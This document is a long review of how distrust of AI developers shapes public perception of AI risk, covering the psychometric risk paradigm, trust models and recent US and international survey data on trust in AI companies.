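# How distrust of AI developers shapes public risk perception and safety policy

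## How researchers measure perceived risk and trust

Distrust of AI developers, the companies that build and run AI systems, affects how dangerous people think the technology is and what rules they want for it. Hardly anyone outside those companies can inspect a large AI model or rerun the tests on it, so people judge the risk partly by whether they think the developers are competent and honest. The public was in much the same position with nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified food long before AI. Psychologists began studying those hazards in the 1970s, and researchers now apply their methods and terms to AI.

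The basic measure is perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge a hazard to be on a rating scale. It can differ greatly from expert estimates of harm. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2010) reprints a 1970s comparison in which laypeople ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Laypeople ranked X-rays 22nd, and experts ranked them 7th. Ignorance of the death toll explains little of this difference, because laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are somewhat similar to the technical ones. Experts' judgements of risk stay close to expected deaths, while laypeople's also depend on other factors, such as whether a hazard could kill a great many people at once or harm future generations.

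### Dread risk and unknown risk

The psychometric paradigm is a research tradition that tries to measure which qualities of a hazard shape how people perceive its risk. It goes back to *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands to judge 30 items, from skiing and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only each item's benefit to society and others only its risk. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest against it, so a 20 meant twice the benefit or twice the risk. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable as it stood or how many times safer it would have to become. Finally, they rated every item on nine qualities, including how far a person can control the risk, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or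 in large numbers.

Nine ratings for each of 30 items are hard to compare by eye, and they overlap. If people call a hazard voluntary, they also tend to call it controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that uses this overlap to find a few underlying dimensions from which researchers could reconstruct most of the ratings. Each quality has a loading on each dimension, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two are correlated.

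Two dimensions, dread risk and unknown risk, explained most of the variation in how people rated hazards. A hazard scores high on dread risk when people feel that they cannot control it, when it evokes gut-level dread, when it could be catastrophic or fatal, and when some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. It scores high on unknown risk when the harm is new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented this line of research in *Science* as an aid to policymakers. The two dimensions were less distinct in the 1978 data, where dread and catastrophic potential loaded slightly more heavily on the factor that included newness and lack of knowledge than on the other factor, which mostly reflected whether a mishap would be fatal. The clearer split came from later studies, including one that covered 81 hazards and 15 qualities.

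Nuclear power is an example of how an item's ratings determine its position on the two factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study almost exactly with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. For each quality, the table gives the participants' average rating of nuclear power, their average rating across all 30 items, and the quality's loadings on the two factors.

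| Quality (what a 7 means) | Nuclear power | All 30 items | Loading on dread | Loading on unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (involuntary) | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Immediacy (delayed) | 4.39 | 3.59 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Known to those exposed (not known) | 3.59 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Known to science (not known) | 2.47 | 2.40 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Control (controllable) | 2.19 | 4.32 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
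| Newness (old) | 3.73 | 5.33 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Scale of harm (catastrophic) | 5.97 | 3.19 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| Dread (dreaded) | 5.28 | 2.84 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Severity (certain to be fatal) | 5.71 | 4.16 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

Nuclear power's score on the dread factor can be calculated by multiplying each rating's distance from the average, in standard deviations, by its dread loading. The dread rating is 2.65 standard deviations above average and has a loading of 0.90, so it contributes about 2.4. Controllability adds another 2.1, because both its distance from the average and its loading are negative. The nine products add up to 9.6. Dividing by the sum of the squared loadings, 3.31, puts nuclear power about 2.9 standard deviations above the average hazard on dread, farther from the average than any other hazard on the list. The same calculation with the unknown-risk loadings gives only about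 0.75. Nuclear power's relative newness raises that score, but the near-certainty that an accident would be fatal lowers it.

In 1978 nuclear power stood out on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it was still dreaded but ranked only 10th of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, so a hazard can become familiar and remain dreaded. Overall, perceptions changed little in 35 years. The two rankings of perceived risk correlate at 0.83, and two factors still account for 84% of the variation in the nine qualities. But both samples are small and neither was drawn at random from the population, so a shift in a single hazard's position is only a rough indication of how public perception changed.

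Dread and unknown risk differ in both the strength and the direction of their relationship to perceived risk. Slovic considers dread the more important factor. The higher a hazard scores on it, the more people want its risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they want. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, hazards that scored higher on unknown risk had lower perceived risk, largely because the items that people judged most dangerous included familiar ones such as handguns and smoking. The classic method therefore gives only weak grounds for expecting novelty alone to make people afraid, though commentators often attribute fear of AI to its novelty.

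### What happens when people rate AI

The fullest application to AI is *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They recruited an online panel of 1,100 people, matched to the German population on age, gender, education and region, and each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements. Participants said how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they would see it as positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

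Perceived risk averaged +34.7 across the statements, perceived benefit −5.2 and overall value −19.7. Respondents rated misuse by criminals as the greatest risk (+68.4), followed closely by AI that supervises people's private lives (+67.1) and AI that determines warfare (+66.4). They rated only a few statements as safer than neutral, including AI being humorous (−22.5) and AI keeping elderly people company in conversation (−5.9).

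These studies use the psychometric paradigm's rating method but leave out its nine qualities. Participants rated risk directly, but did not rate how dreaded, controllable or well understood each development was. The resulting maps plot risk against benefit, so they do not show where AI falls on dread and unknown risk, unlike the table above, which does so for nuclear power. The closest item to a controllability rating is the statement that within ten years humans will no longer be able to control AI. The public thought this more likely than not (+18.1) and very risky (+57.2), which at least resembles the profile of a dreaded hazard.

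The German data clearly show an inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Across the 71 statements, the riskier a development seemed, the less useful it seemed (a correlation of −0.52). Across the 1,100 people, those who saw more risk in AI in general saw less benefit in it (−0.64). This link isn't inevitable, because a powerful tool can be both dangerous and useful. Fox-Glassman and Weber, like Fischhoff and colleagues before them, found no relation between perceived risk and benefit across their 30 hazards.

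Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. In the older studies, one group judged risks and another judged benefits, whereas each German participant judged both, one after the other. A quick good or bad feeling about something, which psychologists call affect, can influence both answers. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people adjust their views of risk and benefit to keep them from conflicting, and they acknowledge that brief statements capture feelings more than considered judgement. The wording probably contributes too, since statements such as "AI improves our health" and "AI destroys humanity" already imply whether the outcome is good or bad.

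The same group then put the 71 statements to 119 academic AI researchers, most of them working in Germany. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers with those of the German panel.

| Average rating (−100 to +100) | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Perceived risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
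| Perceived benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers also gave benefit more weight relative to risk than the public did. As a predictor of overall value, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk for the researchers and about twice as much for the public. Perceived risk and benefit were less strongly correlated among the researchers (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64), so the researchers seem to have found it easier to see a development as both useful and dangerous.

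The researchers rated several developments as riskier than the public did, including AI that "knows everything about me" (74.4 against 60.8) and AI that divides society (58.3 against 46.7). The two groups differed most over particular applications. The public rated self-driving cars as fairly risky (+36.1), while the researchers rated them as slightly safe (−11.1). The groups also disagreed about how likely a loss of human control is, which the researchers thought unlikely (−24.2).

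The gap between experts and the public should also be discounted somewhat. The paper describes the effects as generally small. Its experts were recruited through personal networks and published email addresses, and anyone with basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field could take part. Each person rated only 15 statements, so each expert figure for a single statement is based on about 25 researchers. The median researcher was 36 and the median member of the public 51. Older people in the public sample saw more risk, so age may explain some of the difference. The experts were also academics, and the study has no separate sample of people who work at AI companies, whose judgement of risk the public most often has to take on trust.

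There is less evidence from other countries. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI, but their overall judgments weighted risk almost as heavily as benefit, while the Germans weighted benefit about twice as heavily as risk. Both were small convenience samples, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that the German pattern holds everywhere. All these ratings also predate the AI systems of 2026.

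*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) points out that research on AI attitudes deals almost entirely in population means, which can conceal groups of people who combine their worries in quite different ways. Fox-Glassman and Weber give a similar warning about the older hazard studies. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States using scenarios of AI in use. Participants identified a wider range of risks on their own than earlier work had suggested, but they had a blind spot about how AI is developed. People can use these tools competently and still be unaware of the potentially harmful ways in which companies develop them. Outsiders can observe development less than any other part of the business, so they have to rely on trust when they judge it.

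### Trust in whom, and to do what

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*, define social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. People place this kind of trust in a stranger's work when they have no way to check it. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, call this "role-based trust" and use "social trust" to mean faith in other people in general. From here on, this report uses "social trust" as Siegrist and colleagues define it.

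Eiser and White use the English weather to explain why trust matters more in some situations than in others. On an August afternoon with a blue sky, a walker leaves the umbrella at home. In April a blue sky doesn't show whether it will stay dry, so the walker checks the forecast. The more uncertain people are, the more they rely on someone else's judgement, and they choose someone they believe knows more than they do and will report it honestly. Their judgement of a hazard then depends partly on their opinion of that person, just as the walker's estimate of the chance of rain depends on an opinion of the forecaster.

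The forecaster in this example assesses the hazard and reports on it. A hazard manager, which can be a company, agency or person, has the heavier job of keeping a hazard under control. An AI developer fits that description because it decides how to train a system, which tests to run, what safeguards to add and when to release it. It also does the forecaster's job, since much of what the public hears about the dangers of a new model comes from the company that made it. But unlike a forecaster, the developer sells the product whose dangers it reports on, which is bound to affect trust.

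Researchers have linked trust to many qualities, including fairness, consistency, openness, past performance and shared values. Eiser and White find that these reduce to about three: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty. Expertise makes up trust in competence, the belief that whoever manages a hazard can keep it under control. Care and honesty make up trust in motives, the belief that the manager is honest and shares one's values. People can easily have one kind of trust without the other. For example, someone may think an AI company employs the best engineers in the world and also think it would keep quiet about a bad test result. In the surveys that Eiser and White review, industry and politicians score much lower than scientists and doctors, especially on care and honesty.

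Most of this evidence is correlational. People who think a company is honest also trust it, but they may call it honest because they already trust it. The direction of cause is also unclear between trust and perceived risk, and the strength of that link varies considerably from hazard to hazard. Average levels of trust also don't show how trust will change after bad news. Slovic's asymmetry principle addresses that change, claiming that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

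A survey question about trust in AI can refer to at least three things: the technology, the organisation that develops it, or that organisation's leaders. Trust in the technology concerns whether it will work, such as whether a chatbot's answer will be right or a car will brake in time. Trust in the developer concerns its abilities and incentives. Many people know the developer's leaders from the news and may like or dislike them for reasons unrelated to safety. Someone can rely on a chatbot every day while distrusting the firm behind it, or respect a firm's researchers but not its chief executive. If a survey asks only "How much do you trust AI?", respondents can answer about any of these, and the resulting percentage does not show which they chose.

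In Eiser and White's postal surveys about mobile phones and about building on former industrial land, respondents reported high trust in friends and family as sources of information on the risks. Yet those in the mobile phone survey said that, on average, they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that respondents were answering an easier question than the one asked, something like whether they trust their friends in general.

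The German AI study included a short scale of interpersonal trust, the general tendency to think well of other people. Brauner and colleagues left the scale out of their models of perceived AI risk because it was not a significant predictor. They did not ask about the kind of trust more relevant to this report, whether participants trusted the companies that build AI.

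## How much the public trusts AI companies

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University surveyed US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026 and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When it came to the leaders of AI companies, 3% had a lot of trust, 21% had some, 29% had not much and 45% had none at all. The survey sampled 1,202 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

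Anthropic (2026), the AI developer that makes the Claude models, commissioned a much larger survey. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its US online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The other 85% includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know", so the figure doesn't measure distrust. Anthropic presents its own policy proposals alongside the results, which gives it a stake in how people read them, though the low score reflects poorly on its own industry.

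Gallup surveys US adults every year with Bentley University. In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some" (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) when asked "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* also describes a widespread lack of confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

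Morning Consult, a polling firm that sells brand tracking to companies, measures trust in two ways. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 that asked which institutions people trust to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net trust of −14, meaning that the share who trusted them was 14 points smaller than the share who did not. The firm also runs continuous surveys that ask whether people trust a named brand "to do the right thing". In those surveys, 25% of Americans trust the average leading AI brand, 17% distrust it, and 58% have no opinion.

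### How wording changes the result

These surveys all took place in the United States within about a year, and their results still differ widely.

| Who is judged | Trusted to do what | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Not specified | 24% trust, 74% little or none | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| AI companies | Decide how AI is developed and used | 15% trust | Anthropic, November–December 2025 |
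| AI companies | Use AI responsibly | Net trust −14 | Laughlin, May 2026 |
| Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% trust | Gallup, 2026 |
| Average leading AI brand | Do the right thing | 25% trust, 17% distrust | Laughlin, March–April 2026 |

The two Morning Consult results are the most comparable, since the same firm collected them within weeks of each other. Part of the difference comes from people who have no opinion. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer about AI leaders, while 73% of Morning Consult's had no opinion of Anthropic and 80% had none of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many Americans evidently distrust AI companies as a group without having a view on particular ones. When they do know a company, they may be thinking of a product they like. For example, 32% trust OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and 23% don't.

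A question about leaders makes people think of famous and very rich executives. CNBC and Generation Lab polled more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 on whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him. Other questions don't specify what the leaders are being trusted to do. One example is YouGov's US poll question from 13 November 2026, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), which someone could answer based on character alone.

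"Businesses" is an even looser term, because it covers every bank or shop that uses AI as well as the firms that build it. In Morning Consult's May survey, people trusted retailers (−11), banks (−7) and their own employer (−6) more than AI companies to use AI responsibly, so Gallup's 27% is probably somewhat higher than it would be for developers alone.

Poll results on trust in AI itself depend partly on the answer options. In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 US adults how much they trust information provided by AI. Its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 5% had a lot of trust and 45% had some, so half could be counted as trusting AI. Four months later, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how much of the time people can trust information generated by AI. Only 21% said most or almost all of the time, and 76% said rarely or only some of the time. BusinessGhana's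 *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust* summarises this as more than three-quarters not trusting AI. Someone who finds chatbots right about half the time could honestly choose "some trust" in the first poll and "only some of the time" in the second, and so be reported as trusting AI in one and distrusting it in the other.

### Whether trust has collapsed

The survey result that best fits a collapse in public trust, meaning a rapid fall from a high level, comes from the annual trust survey by Edelman, a public relations firm. US trust in AI companies fell from 50% to 35% over five years. However, that period ended in 2024, and few people had ever used a chatbot when it began, so many of the early answers probably reflected a general liking for technology firms.

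Newer figures show a milder decline in trust. Gallup's 27% is down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Gallup describes the drop as the end of two years of gradual improvement. Morning Consult's average net trust across ten AI brands also rose and then fell, from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October and 8.5 by April 2026. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the average fell by about 1.4 points, and seven of the ten brands lost trust. xAI lost the most, at 5.5 points, while Google's Gemini gained 6.

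International survey results have changed even less. The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 50% agreed in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, though the set of countries has changed over time. In Edelman's latest survey, trust in technology companies fell by 3 points worldwide. However, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) notes that trust in nearly every other institution also fell, including education, health care and financial services. The drop is therefore weak evidence of a reaction against AI.

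Trust in AI itself has fallen more sharply, and so has young adults' trust in businesses that use it. Morning Consult found that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Gallup found that among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Generation Z also had the lowest net trust in Morning Consult's brand figures, at 4.1 compared with 17.7 for millennials. Some of that gap is unrelated to AI, because Generation Z tends to give all kinds of brands low marks, and Morning Consult doesn't report a decline comparable to Gallup's.

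The surveys differ on which party's supporters have lost more trust. Gallup finds the largest fall among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, although they remain the most trusting group. Morning Consult finds that Republicans' trust in AI brands held near 18 while Democrats' fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026. The questions and periods differ, and neither result is enough to conclude that distrust of AI companies is becoming partisan.

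Americans' trust in AI companies was already low in 2023, recovered a little and then lost part of that gain, so it had not collapsed by the spring of 2026. It may have fallen more sharply since then. Morning Consult's data end before that summer's security incidents, and Quinnipiac's 74% from September shows the level of opinion but not how it changed.

### Comparison with other industries

AI ranks tenth for distrust among the 198 product categories compared by Morning Consult. Among people who have heard of a typical AI brand, 25.5% distrust it. Tobacco ranks first at 32.2%, followed by chemicals at 29.2%, and social media is just behind AI at 25.4%. A high ranking doesn't necessarily mean that people consider a product dangerous, because they can also distrust a brand for overcharging or because they dislike what it sells. Waxing salons and hard seltzers, for example, rank above AI, though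 the public presumably doesn't see them as a greater danger.

British results are similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI firms. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds tobacco and gambling firms far more unpopular.

Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) found that 76% of people worldwide trusted the technology sector to do what is right, while 49% trusted AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) instead concludes from surveys in Europe and the United States that people trust AI's makers even less than AI. Both can be true if people think of phones and search engines when asked about "the technology sector" and of executives when asked about "makers". In Morning Consult's May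 survey, Americans trusted AI companies slightly more than "large tech companies" (−18) to use AI responsibly, so the general reputation of technology firms doesn't always help AI companies.

### Comparison with other countries

Distrust of AI companies is much weaker in most of Asia, Africa and South America. Laughlin compares countries by their trust in ChatGPT, the AI brand that Morning Consult tracks in the most countries. For each country with both figures available, the table shows ChatGPT's net trust in April 2026 beside the country's score on a general index of trust in institutions (Edelman, 2026). Edelman surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025 (*Trust Amid Insularity*, 2026).

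| Country | General trust index | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 72 | 80.4 |
| India | 74 | 72.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 73 | 55.2 |
| Indonesia | 73 | 54.8 |
| South Korea | 46 | 47.1 |
| Spain | 45 | 35.8 |
| Germany | 44 | 21.8 |
| Japan | 38 | 21.0 |
| France | 42 | 19.9 |
| United States | 47 | 18.0 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 11.2 |

Much of the difference between countries seems to reflect how much people trust institutions in general, rather than their views of AI. Net trust in ChatGPT is high in all four countries with high general trust, and lower in all seven with low general trust. General trust doesn't explain all of the difference, though. South Koreans and Americans trust institutions almost equally, but net trust in ChatGPT is 29 points higher in South Korea.

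The pattern is similar in China, which scores 80 on the general trust index, 33 points above the United States. Jones puts the gap in trust in technology companies at around 30 points and says it is wider for AI companies. In Edelman's 2025 figures, 72% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Americans trusted AI, a gap of 40 points. General trust would then account for most of the gap in trust in AI, but not all of it. Jones also points out that the Chinese government tightly controls information, which makes high trust there harder to interpret.

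Distrust of AI extends beyond the English-speaking developed world, where Laughlin describes it as almost entirely concentrated. ChatGPT's net trust averages 9.7 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the other countries. But it is about as low in Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0), and lower in Russia (12.7) than in the United States. The English-speaking countries stand out more for their trend. Of the 15 countries with a published yearly change, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, by 1.4 to 6.5 points. It rose by 4.6 points in Britain, and trust in Gemini rose in all 15.

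Sampling may exaggerate the gap in trust between rich and poor countries, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. A University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, which Stanford HAI describes, also found more trust in AI in emerging economies, and the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

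### Using AI while distrusting its makers

Americans are using AI much more than they did, but their trust in it has not kept up. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March 2026 that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* puts that figure at 37% in April 2025 and describes trust as flat over the same period. Morning Consult reported that chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

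People who use AI more also trust it more. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home trust AI companies more than other people do.

If each group's rate of trust had stayed fixed, growing use alone would have raised average trust by several points. In April 2025, 14% of NORC's respondents used AI daily in their personal lives, 12% weekly, 23% occasionally and 51% never. Weighting each group's rate of trust by its share gives an overall figure of about 43%. By November the shares were 21%, 16%, 26% and 38%, and the same calculation gives about 51%. The April figure is hypothetical because NORC measured trust only in November. Flat trust in a period of fast adoption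 suggests either that existing users became more sceptical or that newcomers trust AI less than earlier users did.

Relying on a chatbot's answers doesn't require trust in its developer. Someone who asks for a recipe or a paragraph of code can see whether the answer works, and loses little if it doesn't. The contrast between use and trust is therefore less of a contradiction than Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, suggests in calling it a striking one. Casual users may only need to trust themselves to use AI responsibly, which Americans do by a margin of 16 points in Morning Consult's May survey.

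Americans also expect AI to help in some areas and do harm in others. More expect it to improve their daily lives over the next five years than to worsen them (+7), and the margin is larger for health care (+14). But more expect it to worsen privacy (−24) and democracy and elections (−16) than to improve them. Someone who gives up a useful AI tool loses its benefits immediately and does almost nothing to protect elections, so even strong distrust of the companies gives them little reason to stop using it.

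Sales and user numbers are poor evidence that the public trusts AI developers, partly because some use isn't a free choice. The share of Americans who use AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, as employers brought in the tools. In a Morning Consult survey, 23% of respondents agreed that AI companies are forcing their products on consumers. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 73% used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally in late 2025, and 55% had at least some trust in the information it gave them. In Gallup's 2026 survey, only 20% of that age group trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

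## How distrust of a manager raises perceived risk

People who cannot check an AI system themselves judge its danger partly by what they think of its developer. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed a set of safety tests. A reader who doubts the company's competence will think the tests may have missed something, while one who doubts its motives will think it may have chosen easy tests or hidden a bad result. Either doubt makes an accident seem more likely, though neither reader has learned anything new about the model. Doubt about motives also gives readers reason not to rely on the company's reports, whereas they could expect an honest but incompetent company to report the failures it noticed.

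In *Public perception of risk*, a review for the UK government's Foresight programme, Eiser (2004) uses a visit to the doctor to explain why motives matter. The patient relies on the doctor to predict how an illness will develop and recommend what to do about it. The prediction takes only expertise, but the recommendation also depends on what the doctor is trying to achieve. Patients normally assume the doctor wants them to get better. A patient who learned that the doctor earned a commission on every operation might accept the diagnosis and still refuse the surgery.

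### Shared values

The salient value similarity model, which Siegrist and colleagues applied to judgements of risk and benefit, describes how people judge a manager's motives. They trust managers who seem to share the values that matter in the case at hand. These values are called "salient" because different situations bring different values to mind. A parent thinking about chatbots and teenagers may ask whether an AI company would give up users to protect children. Someone worried about foreign rivals may ask whether the same company takes national security seriously. These two people could agree on the facts about the company and still disagree about whether to trust it.

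Judging someone's values takes little technical knowledge, so people who don't know how a language model works can still have an opinion on whether its developer's chief executive cares about the right things. Values are therefore a convenient basis for judging complicated technologies, and a remark about jobs or money can affect how dangerous a company's products seem.

*Test of a Trust and Confidence Model in the Applied Context* (2003), a study of the risks of electromagnetic fields, separates trust, which comes from similar values, from confidence, which comes from past performance. Either can lead people to cooperate with a manager, and the two sometimes interact. This distinction resembles the one between trust in motives and trust in competence.

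Extensions of this work suggest that a manager's motives matter somewhat more than competence. However, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, describe the statistical difference as marginal, because people who rate a manager highly on one usually rate the manager highly on the other.

### Whether trust replaces knowledge

If people use trust as a substitute for knowledge, it should matter most for the hazards they know least about. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) tested this in *Perception of Hazards* by asking 91 American students to rate 25 hazards on their risk and benefit to American society. The students also rated their own knowledge of each hazard and their confidence in the authorities regulating it. Those with more confidence in the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but only for hazards they felt they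 knew little about.

The result became one of the best-known findings on trust and risk, and it seems to apply directly to AI. People's opinions of developers should strongly affect how dangerous they think the developers' models are now, and this effect should weaken as people learn more about the technology.

Pauer and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 and did not find this pattern. They asked nearly identical questions about the 25 original hazards and eight new ones, and registered their main analysis in advance. Their 1,070 participants were American online workers and students in Germany and the Netherlands. People who trusted the authorities still saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger for hazards they felt well informed about (a standardised coefficient of −0.18) than for hazards they felt they knew little about (−0.15). This difference is statistically significant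 and runs in the opposite direction from the original finding, but it is so small that feeling informed made hardly any practical difference to the link between trust and perceived risk.

Pauer and colleagues offer two explanations. The original result may have been a false positive, since 91 students is a small sample for detecting that one variable changes the effect of another. Or people may have changed, because they can now look up a hazard online and form their own opinion without deferring to the authorities. Viklund's doctoral thesis *Risk Policy* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2003) reports that the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also found a weaker link among better-informed people at about the time of the original study. That is weak evidence against a false positive. Other studies have tested the idea on one hazard at a time, with mixed results.

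In the newer data, a lack of personal control did more than a lack of knowledge to make people rely on trust. The coefficient was −0.13 when people felt they had less control over a hazard and −0.10 when they felt they had more. The difference was larger for hazards they encountered often, with coefficients of −0.27 and −0.20. Pauer and colleagues had not clearly specified these analyses in advance, so they treat them as exploratory. The idea is still plausible, because people who cannot reduce a danger themselves, as a cyclist can by riding more carefully, have to depend on someone who can.

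Of the hazards on the list, social media is the most similar to AI. Participants encountered it more often than any other hazard, and it ranked second for how much they felt they knew about it (5.69 out of 7). Yet only lobbying and climate change scored lower for confidence in the authorities regulating them. If AI follows the same course, most people will come to feel familiar with it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich's result would imply that trust then stops mattering to perceived risk, but the larger and more recent study does not support that prediction.

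### How strong the link is

A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together, and its square gives the share of variance they have in common. Bullock and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between trust and perceived risk for AI, so differences in trust statistically account for about 15% of the variation in perceived risk. The rest comes from other factors, including measurement error.

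The same figure can sound larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. Someone whose trust is one standard deviation below average will, on average, perceive 0.39 standard deviations more risk than a typical person. If both sets of answers follow a bell curve, the less trusting of two randomly chosen people will also see more risk about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A link of this size can matter a good deal across a whole population, even though it is little help in predicting what any one person thinks.

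Studies of older hazards have found correlations on both sides of that figure.

| Study | Country | Trust in whom | Correlation with perceived risk | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biel and Dahlstrand | Sweden | Nuclear waste experts | −0.63 | 40% |
| Viklund | United Kingdom | Companies, politicians and people in general | −0.45 | 20% |
| Viklund | Sweden | Companies, politicians and people in general | −0.33 | 11% |
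| Viklund | Spain | Companies, politicians and people in general | −0.23 | 5% |
| Pauer and colleagues | United States, Germany and the Netherlands | Authorities regulating 33 hazards | −0.22 | 5% |

Viklund considers the −0.63 an outlier. It comes from a 1995 study of about 1,300 Swedes in four municipalities that were possible sites for a nuclear waste store, and he knew of no study that had replicated it. His own figures come from surveys in 1996, around the tenth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, in which respondents answered 42 questions about trust and rated 34 risks. In Sweden, perceived risk correlated more strongly with trust in corporations (mostly above 0.3 in size) than with trust in politicians or in other people (about 0.2). This is relevant to AI because the hazard manager is usually a company.

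Some of the variation between studies comes from their methods. Chrysochoidis, Strada and Krystallis, in *Public trust in institutions and information sources*, reviewed 27 studies and found that researchers do not define trust consistently. The measured link between trust and perceived risk also depends on the answer format. According to Viklund, Sjöberg found that the two shared 15% of their variance when people gave numerical ratings, but 30% when they agreed or disagreed with statements (correlations of about 0.39 and 0.55 in size). The link also tends to be stronger for nuclear risks than for most others.

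Sjöberg concluded from such figures that researchers had exaggerated the importance of trust. He also objected that many claims about it rested on case studies or speculation. In 1993, Slovic cited 15 papers as evidence that a lack of trust lay behind disputes over hazardous technologies. Viklund, whose thesis Sjöberg supervised, similarly points out that several of them contained no data on the matter.

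Siegrist and colleagues replied that Sjöberg had asked about trust too generally, and that questions about trust in the managers of a particular hazard would show a stronger link. When Sjöberg then tried both kinds of question, answers to the specific ones predicted perceived risk better, but the link was still weak to moderate. In Viklund's surveys, general trust was the better predictor, so the choice of question does not settle the dispute.

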